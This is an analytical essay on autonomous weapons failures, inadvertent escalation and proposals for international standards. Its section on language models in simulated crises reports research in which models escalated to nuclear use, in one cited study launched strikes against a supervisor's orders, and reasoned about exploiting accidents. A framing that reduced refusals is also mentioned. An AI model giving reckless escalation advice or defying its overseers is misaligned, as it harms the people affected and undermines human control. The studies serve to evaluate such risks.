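Ukraine's other air defences seem to have limited the damage from the Starshield outages. UNN's *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 percent between 14 and 24 October. Ukraine's interceptor drones largely need Starshield to reach the necessary speed, but Ukraine also uses many other kinds of air defence. The small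 drop is only weak evidence of how well variety protects a force, because it covers just ten days and Russia may have changed its attacks during that time.

A boat that loses its link can stop, but a winged drone falls. A weapon that can continue its mission without a link neither stops nor falls, which is one reason armies at war want more autonomy. But such weapons depend on shared software instead of a shared network, and nobody can call them back if that software is wrong.

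### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire because its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces the error to how the computer handled time.

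The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software converted this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could store only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth it counted. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to a third of a second.

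Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where it would appear next and examined only that area, called the range gate. The timing error shifted the range gate far enough for the system to lose the missile, which was flying at about five times the speed of sound.

| Hours since the last restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
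| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, Patriot's range gate had shifted by half its size, and the system could no longer track a Scud. Its designers had expected it to fight slower aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, Patriot batteries stayed in fixed positions, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

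On 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the US Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long, but they released a modified version of the software on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without specifying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

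Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The officials could also have used the Israeli data to calculate the number that the message left out. If eight hours of running cause a 20 percent shift and the error grows steadily, 20 hours cause a 50 percent shift. According to GAO, the officials never did this calculation.

Every Patriot with the same software had the same flaw, and the time since its last restart determined whether it could still track a Scud. A second battery that had been running just as long would also have missed the missile, but one restarted that morning could have tracked it. Even identical units can therefore back each other up if people operate them differently.

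Ding argues that Dhahran fits neither of the older theories. The cause was well understood and a fix existed, so the accident was not an unforeseeable combination of faults. He adds that a better culture within the army could not have prevented it, because the problem came from the gap between the soldiers and the contractor's programmers. This second claim goes too far. Israeli commanders recorded how their batteries performed, while US commanders refused to attach recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. An organisation that studied small failures would have wanted those recordings, and a message telling crews to restart every eight hours would probably have saved the 28 soldiers without any new software.

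### How weapons software is developed

Ding argues more broadly that the older theories start too late, because they look at what a military does once it has a system. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety came during concept development. US military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which a contractor completes requirements, design, programming and testing in sequence. Soldiers and sailors first try the system near the end, when changing its basic design costs too much. The system they receive may then have confusing controls, hazards that nobody found because the programmers didn't know how crews would use it, and known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

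*Machine Failing* compares four cases, using official inquiries, declassified documents and interviews with people who built and tested the systems.

| System | Users' part in its development | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis on the *Vincennes*, 1988 | The navy discussed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours | The crew misread an airliner's course and shot it down |
| Patriot, 2003 | Feedback came when development was nearly complete | Batteries shot down two friendly aircraft |
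| Steering system of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The contractor's work went ahead without the navy's own experts on usability | The ship hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died |
| Kessel Run flight planner, 2021 | Users tried frequent new versions | Programmers fixed an overload within 12 hours, during the evacuation of Kabul |

Some of the evidence predates the accidents, so it can't be a product of hindsight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, to the point of "literally screaming" at his boss. He lost the argument, and the *Vincennes* crew later reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Government auditors who interviewed people about Aegis before the shootdown also found that its tests were unrealistic,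 because crews could often guess when a simulated attack would come and from which direction.

The *McCain* case also counts against the idea in high-reliability research that workarounds help experienced crews stay safe. The destroyer's captain did not understand some of the steering system's automation, so he got used to running it in backup mode. But this mode removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering. On 21 August 2017, about an hour after he had switched to it, confusion over who was controlling the ship led to a sudden turn into the tanker's path. Investigators also blamed poor training and exhaustion. When the navy later asked its crews about the system, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

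The planning software scheduled flights for the Kabul airlift, which evacuated more than 120,000 people and involved far more traffic than the software's designers had allowed for. When the software began to fail, the Kessel Run team tested changes on a separate copy while liaison officers asked the planners what they needed.

The study makes a good case that early feedback from users prevents some accidents, but it can't show how many. Ding chose three American systems that had accidents and one that did well, and did not count the waterfall projects that ran safely. The successful case lasted only 17 days, and a mistake in it would probably have diverted an aircraft rather than killed people. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

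Frequent updates can also spread faults, because a military that can update all its drones overnight can introduce a new flaw into all of them at once. It can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few units first, but the others then keep the old fault for longer. At Dhahran, where officials already knew that the old software lost accuracy within eight hours, waiting was more dangerous than risking a new flaw.

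### Recent failures of drone boats and aircraft

In July 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats off California. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water, where rescuers picked him up.

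Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both incidents on software failures combined with human error. The boats' onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with separate autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. Buying from several suppliers, as is usually advised, makes a fleet less likely to fail all at once, but it also requires more connections between different companies' programs, and each connection can go wrong.

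In an earlier test in May 2025, the navy tried to launch 30 boats that used Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their commands and stopped, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, which reposts a Wall Street Journal report, adds that navy staff accused company representatives of misguiding the military. The navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

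The best-explained case of 2026 is the loss of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force. It crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April, injuring no one. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) states that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed in May with corrected software.

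| Failure | Software | Communications | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 boats stop, May 2025 | Boats rejected commands | None reported | Alleged bad guidance from the company |
| Support boat capsizes, mid-2025 | Programs failed to work together | No radio fault reported | Unspecified error |
| Boats collide, July 2025 | A stalled boat, and programs that failed to work together | No radio fault reported | Unspecified error |
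| Two dozen boats drift, August 2025 | None reported | Starlink failed worldwide | The navy relied on one network |
| YFQ-42A crashes, April 2026 | Autopilot miscalculated weight and balance | None reported | None reported |

The causes of some other failures are not public. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes US Air Force tests in November 2025 in which one Anduril Altius drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiralled down. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, reports that a US underwater drone had stopped working before Iran seized it near the Strait of Hormuz in September.

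None of these machines attacked the wrong target, and most were prototypes in tests meant to find faults. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* relays the company's fair point that critics should weigh a few failures against thousands of flight hours. Without the full record of hours and failures, we can't tell from these cases how often such systems fail. Almost all the cases also come from the United States, probably because its press can find out more.

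The same types of boat now carry explosives. In July 2026 the navy steered an armed BlackSea boat into a decommissioned warship in an exercise that went as planned. A few days earlier, US forces had used a Saronic boat in an attack at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). A boat that accelerates without warning is far more dangerous with a warhead on board, and the navy has not said publicly whether it has fixed the faults of 2025.

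## How an accident could escalate a conflict

If a drone boat suddenly speeds up and rams a foreign patrol ship, killing sailors, its owner sees the collision as an accident, but the sailors' government has to decide whether it was an attack. If that government retaliates, the two countries may end up in a fight that neither wanted. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more severe without any government choosing that. Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems could cause it in three ways, each under different conditions.

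| Route | What happens | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misread accident | A weapon kills another country's people by mistake, and their government retaliates | The harm is serious, the cause is unclear and an attack seems plausible |
| Automated exchange | Opposing systems respond to each other faster than people can follow | Both sides let systems use force without approval, and nothing limits the replies |
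| Faulty warning or advice | Software reports an attack that isn't happening, or recommends a reckless response, and leaders act on it | Leaders can't check it in time and fear that waiting is more dangerous than acting |

### Accidents that look like attacks

How a government interprets an accident depends partly on how many deliberate attacks it expects. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a quiet year, nine in ten missiles that cross a border do so by accident. If a crisis makes deliberate attacks 20 times as common and accidents stay as frequent, about 69 percent of crossings are deliberate. The same malfunction is therefore more dangerous in a crisis, even if the weapon is no less reliable, because the government is more likely to mistake it for an attack.

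After an accidental attack, the government that owns the weapon can explain what happened, but a government that attacked on purpose could also blame its software. An honest government may need days to find the cause, especially if the weapon had no radio link.

Governments have nevertheless accepted such explanations, or at least not retaliated. On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to announce that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. That November, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, which would have meant an attack on a NATO member, but by the next day Poland and NATO thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. In 1987, the United States accepted Iraq's claim that it had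 hit the *Stark* by mistake, although 37 sailors had died.

An accident may have helped start the Spanish-American War. The US battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 people. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States was at war with Spain by the end of April. A study that Admiral Hyman Rickover published in 1976 concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's ammunition, though historians still dispute the cause. Many Americans had wanted war before the explosion, which suggests that an accident is more likely to lead to war when people already want to fight.

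Wars that start because one side fears an imminent attack are also rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter counted three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980.

Uncrewed weapons may make some incidents less dangerous, because nobody on board can die. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals played through the same crisis with either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone escalated less than those who lost a crew. Consistent with this result, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

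Lin-Greenberg's finding concerns how a country responds to losing a machine, so it is little reassurance about how a country would respond if a machine killed its people. He also argues that leaders are more willing to send drones on risky missions, which could lead to more incidents even if each is less serious.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing an accident that harms people. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played US officials in a crisis near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, the teams learned that a new American autonomous weapon had misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. Of the teams that had acted aggressively in the first move, 94 percent did so again, and about 65 percent of the teams that had tried to calm the situation at first now acted aggressively too.

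These players represented the country whose weapon had misfired, so the result suggests that even the side at fault may not back down. But in some games, China sought to escalate in response to the misfire, which affected the teams' choices. The experiment does not show how Chinese officials would interpret such a misfire.

### Automated systems that respond to each other

In an automated exchange, one mistaken attack could lead to many more without anyone deciding to continue. If each attack provokes an average of r attacks in reply and r is below 1, one mistaken attack leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − r) attacks, including the first. That is two attacks if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the exchange tends to grow until the weapons run out or someone stops it. Requiring a person to approve each reply lowers r if that person sometimes refuses.

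Scharre calls the feared outcome a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of these contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

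The Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, before recovering most of the loss within the hour. The selling program had followed its instructions exactly, but its interactions with other companies' programs caused the crash, and its users could not have tested those interactions in advance. Militaries have the same problem, because an enemy will not share its software for joint testing.

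An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price steadied and began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which they could do because every trader had accepted their authority. No authority can pause both sides of a war or undo a missile strike, and a country that switches off its own systems first may leave itself open to attack. Hotlines and incident agreements could partly make up for the lack of such an authority.

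The comparison also makes most fighting seem faster than it is. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and a ship carries a limited number of missiles. Commanders have time to notice an exchange that takes an hour. The comparison fits best where the action is nearly instant, as in jamming and cyberattacks, or where opposing forces are so close that their defences have only seconds to respond.

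There is no public record of opposing autonomous weapons drawing two countries into a fight in this way. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, offers some evidence from a war game set in a future crisis in East Asia. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The report also warns that machines may be worse than people at recognising when an opponent wants to calm things down. Because the players and organisers had to imagine how the systems would behave, the game can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

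### Nuclear false alarms

Computers or satellites gave false warnings of nuclear attack at least three times during the Cold War.

| Date and country | What the system reported | Cause | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A large Soviet missile attack | Training data in the live warning system | Officers checked with satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing |
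| 3 June 1980, United States | Numbers of missiles that kept changing | A faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents | The numbers made no sense, and the warning sensors showed no launches |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five US missiles | Sunlight reflected from high clouds towards a satellite | The duty officer expected a real attack to be much larger, and ground radar had not confirmed it |

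In all three cases, people checked the warning against something that did not depend on the faulty part. In 1979 and 1980 this was mainly data straight from the sensors. In 1983 it was also the judgement of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. He reported a false alarm before he could be certain, and later said he had thought the odds were about even.

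The officers also had a few minutes to think. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and American officers needed about six minutes to rule out an attack in 1979. Meanwhile, the US military took steps it could reverse, launching fighter jets in 1979 and starting bomber engines in 1980. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had less time and no separate source of information.

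Better software might have prevented all three alarms. But software that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment could remove the check that worked in 1979, unless officers can still see each source separately.

None of these three alarms led to war, but those outcomes alone can't establish that the risk was low. If each alarm had carried a 63 percent chance of a nuclear launch, there would still have been a 5 percent chance that all three passed without one. The real risk was probably far lower, because the officers found good reasons to doubt the alarms.

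Leaders have also acted on a false warning. On the night of 4 August 1964, two US destroyers off North Vietnam reported a torpedo attack, relying largely on radar and sonar. The commander at the scene soon expressed doubts and recommended a full review before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised him to use military force in the region. Later research concluded that there had been no attack that night. A real attack two days earlier had made the report easier to believe, and Johnson's government was already considering strikes on the North.

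### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models could become another source of faulty advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) points out. Researchers have therefore tested how models behave in hypothetical crises.

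*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment. In each run, copies of one model played eight imaginary nations over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

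All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 percent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose no nuclear actions, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time. All of these models are now badly out of date, and Rivera and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept.

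Simple instructions can reduce escalation in such games. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate, cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But they tested only one model in one scenario, and if so short an instruction can greatly reduce escalation, a careless or hostile prompt might increase it.

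More capable models have also escalated. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), found similar behaviour in 12 later models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

The most widely reported results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

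In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) understates this result by mentioning only threats. The table shows how far each model escalated.

| Share of the model's games in which it reached each level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
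|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The game simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because of this rule. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

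Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. This figure reflects the games' accident rule rather than any tendency of the models to make mistakes. If each side takes ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 88 percent. The models' responses are more informative. Some reasoned that an accident had made them look unpredictable and that they could exploit this. A government that did the same would make its own accidents harder to distinguish from attacks.

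GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a buyer who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was in the games with them.

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. The scoring rules probably contributed, because they rewarded a model for taking more severe actions than its opponent. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side could win outright by gaining enough. Real leaders also have to consider their own cities, allies and political survival.

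### Different games, different answers

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 written crises, varying the country making the decision and adding some sentences that increased the pressure. The models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

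The results differ from Payne's partly because he counted games and the other researchers counted single answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include at least one use. The remaining gap may come from the scoring rules, the opponent's moves and differences between the models.

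The results also varied a great deal when the researchers repeated the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and negotiations in another, with no new information, is unreliable whichever answer is better, and a staff officer who asked only once would not notice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

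The country being advised mattered more than the added sentences. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy rather than bias.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a prompt can change a model's advice. Each of nine models made one decision for a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 percent. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run in every language.

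Those rates are a poor guide to real crises, because launching always won the game and the prompt mentioned no civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Calling the task a game also reduced refusals in the Vals targeting tests. War games may therefore make some models look more aggressive than they would be as real advisers.

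In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players avoided war over several turns, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected more escalation after reading the earlier studies.

### Comparisons with human players

Researchers need people to play the same game as a model to know whether the model is unusually aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues compared their human teams with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each of which simulated 80 games. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the new AI weapon for automated targeting, which suggests more risk, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired on.

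The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Their simulated officials made short statements and rarely objected to one another. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. Real teams can include someone who questions the majority, as one officer on the *Vincennes* did without success.

More recent models also diverged from people as a crisis developed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had between three and six options, so random picks would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round. The students were not experts, so the models'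 different choices were not necessarily worse.

A model can also be a convincing opponent without being a realistic one. According to NSI's *Playing the Adversary*, an AI system playing Russia pressured NATO defence attachés with a coherent mix of economic coercion and deniable operations. It was weaker at representing leaders' psychology and the friction within institutions. That friction includes officers questioning a warning or delaying an order, which helped prevent disaster in 1979 and 1983.

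Simulated games are most useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for finding irrelevant changes that alter their advice. They can't show how likely a real war is, because the designers choose the available actions, the rewards and how often accidents happen. Giving human staff the same crisis with and without a model's advice would be more informative, because it would show whether the advice changes what they recommend.

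### Evidence and analogy

Faulty warnings are the best-supported concern, because false alarms have happened and one contributed to a real attack in 1964. The risk specific to AI is less certain. In experiments, models give inconsistent advice about escalation, but there is no publicly known case of a leader entering a conflict because of such advice.

The historical record of accidents that look like attacks is long and mostly reassuring. But the number of accidents matters as well as the risk from each. If one serious accident in 1,000 led to a war, ten such accidents a year would give about a 10 percent chance of at least one war in a decade. Armed forces that skip tests to keep up with a rival could increase the number of accidents, while replacing crewed patrols with drones could make some accidents less provocative. Nobody has enough data to say which effect will be larger.

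The idea of a flash war rests mainly on the comparison with financial markets and on imagined scenarios, which are weak evidence of how likely one is. The lack of real cases doesn't do much to show that one can't happen, because few opposing forces have yet let their systems respond to each other without people. The danger would be greatest between two countries in a crisis but not yet at war, because one automated exchange could start the war. In Ukraine, by contrast, both sides already attack each other every day, so a few extra strikes by autonomous drones would be hard to notice.

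## The case for and against setting international standards early

An international standard is a rule or practice that several states share, whether or not it is legally binding. States could agree, for example, to test every new weapon against decoys and in bad weather before fielding it, or to limit how long a munition may search for targets. Such standards could reduce accidents and the chance that one starts a conflict. People disagree about what the standards should contain, and about whether to set them now or wait until states understand the weapons better.

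### The argument from reliance

The case for acting early runs as follows:

1. Armed forces come to rely on autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. They buy them in large numbers, write doctrine around them and stop practising the manual alternatives, while the companies that make them gain an interest in further sales.
2. Once armed forces rely on a system, a rule that restricts it costs them more.
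3. Competition rewards countries that cut tests, so the systems they come to rely on will be less safe than they could be.
4. States should therefore agree on standards before they depend on the systems.

*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) quotes Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International calling for new law before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva talks.

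The clearest evidence of reliance concerns software. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic from its supply chain, after the company refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran only hours later, because it was so important to the Maven targeting system. The Pentagon had six months to remove it. But the Pentagon signed a replacement deal with OpenAI on the day of the ban, so it seems to have depended more on having a language model than on having Claude specifically.

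The evidence on lost skills is much thinner. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) warns that relying too much on AI erodes human judgement and that this is hard to fix later, but it gives no data. Ukrainian units stopped almost all operations when their satellite link failed in October, which shows that they depended on it but not that they had forgotten how to fight without it.

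The German research institute GIGA (2026) argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to resist regulation, and that a restriction in one country simply moves development to another. If so, this is also a reason to prefer international rules to national ones.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that states find it easier to give up a weapon before their forces depend on it and before it has advocates inside the bureaucracy. But they also point out that at this early stage nobody knows how useful or harmful the weapon will be, so states may refuse to give up something that could turn out to be decisive.

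Once a military relies on a system, removing it is much harder than improving it. After the Minab strike, for example, US forces could keep using Maven while Palantir added its new check on target intelligence. The second step of the argument is therefore stronger for bans than for standards on testing and design.

Theory supports the claim about competition. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which competitors race to build a powerful AI system and each chooses its own level of safety. More safety slows a competitor down, so each cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. An arms race differs from this model because it has no finish line and because an army that fields unreliable weapons may kill its own soldiers.

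The evidence on how militaries weigh safety against speed is mixed. According to Hiebert, a January 2026 memo from the US defence secretary ordered staff to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to using AI, which could mean safety tests or redundant forms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and rejects the view that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. But Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026) that militaries currently want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively. Even so, a military that wants safe weapons may still cut tests when it fears falling behind.

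### Definitions and existing law

One objection to early standards is that nobody can write a good rule for a technology that is still changing. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) criticized the lack of a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons and proposed one. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) still attributes the slow progress of the Geneva talks largely to disputes over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and as "meaningful human control". GIGA adds that a definition can restrict systems that people properly oversee or miss the most dangerous ones.

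The Conversation points out that better wording alone wouldn't end these disputes, because governments also fear that accepting a definition will limit what they themselves can do. But a rule can work without a complete definition. Scharre and Lamberth find that rules on new weapons work better when they address what a weapon is meant to do and leave out technical details. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. A rule against any deliberate use of gas would have covered both methods.

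A testing standard needs even less agreement. It could apply to any weapon that can attack without a person approving each target, whether or not it uses AI. A state that considers its missile interceptors harmless would have less reason to dispute that wording than the wording of a ban.

Le Poidevin reports that the United States and Russia oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law suffices. International humanitarian law does apply to autonomous weapons. Sweden answered a similar argument in 1994, during the debate on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* reports that Sweden believed these lasers were already illegal, but argued that general principles usually need to be supplemented by a more specific treaty rule before anyone can be certain whether a new weapon is lawful. Such a rule would settle the question for states that disagreed.

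The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

Existing law covers accidents less well than the debate about civilians suggests. Humanitarian law barely addresses fratricide, or a misfire that another government mistakes for an attack. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions but doesn't specify how many trials a weapon needs or how often it may be wrong. An army could therefore comply in good faith and still field a drone that nobody had tested in snow.

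### Whether autonomy would save civilians

If autonomous weapons will make fewer mistakes than soldiers, rules that delay them could cost lives. Heller makes this case in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Real soldiers have biases, strong emotions and physical limits, which affect them most in danger. Heller concludes that, because sensors and AI keep improving, autonomous weapons will eventually comply with humanitarian law better than people do.

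What the crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* did supports his claims about people, but his claims about machines are predictions. His examples include two types of drone from the war in Ukraine, and he notes that it is unclear whether anyone had used either fully autonomously. He therefore had little field data to compare with the record of soldiers, and such data is still missing.

The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. Heller could still be right, because a weapon can be more precise while commanders use it more often or in more crowded places. As with targeting software, a lower error rate can still mean more mistakes if the number of attacks grows faster than the error rate falls.

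Heller is most persuaded by the objection that wars with fewer casualties are easier for democracies to start, although he adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect.

Testing can be worth the delay even if autonomous weapons will eventually save lives. Suppose a weapon that works as promised would save ten civilians a month, and full testing takes six months. Delaying a good weapon for testing would then mean 60 civilians die who could have been saved. But suppose a bad weapon would kill 40 extra civilians a month for six months before anyone withdrew it, and that tests would have revealed the fault. Skipping the tests would then lead to 240 extra deaths. With these invented numbers, skipping tests saves lives on average only if fewer than one weapon in five is bad.

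Nobody can know that proportion without testing. Heller himself would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", and certification would be worth little without good tests.

### Weak rules and distant talks

Some campaigners oppose weak standards because they want strong ones. When the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) warned that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread use of autonomous weapons. A government could buy a dangerous system, sign a vague pledge and describe the system as responsible.

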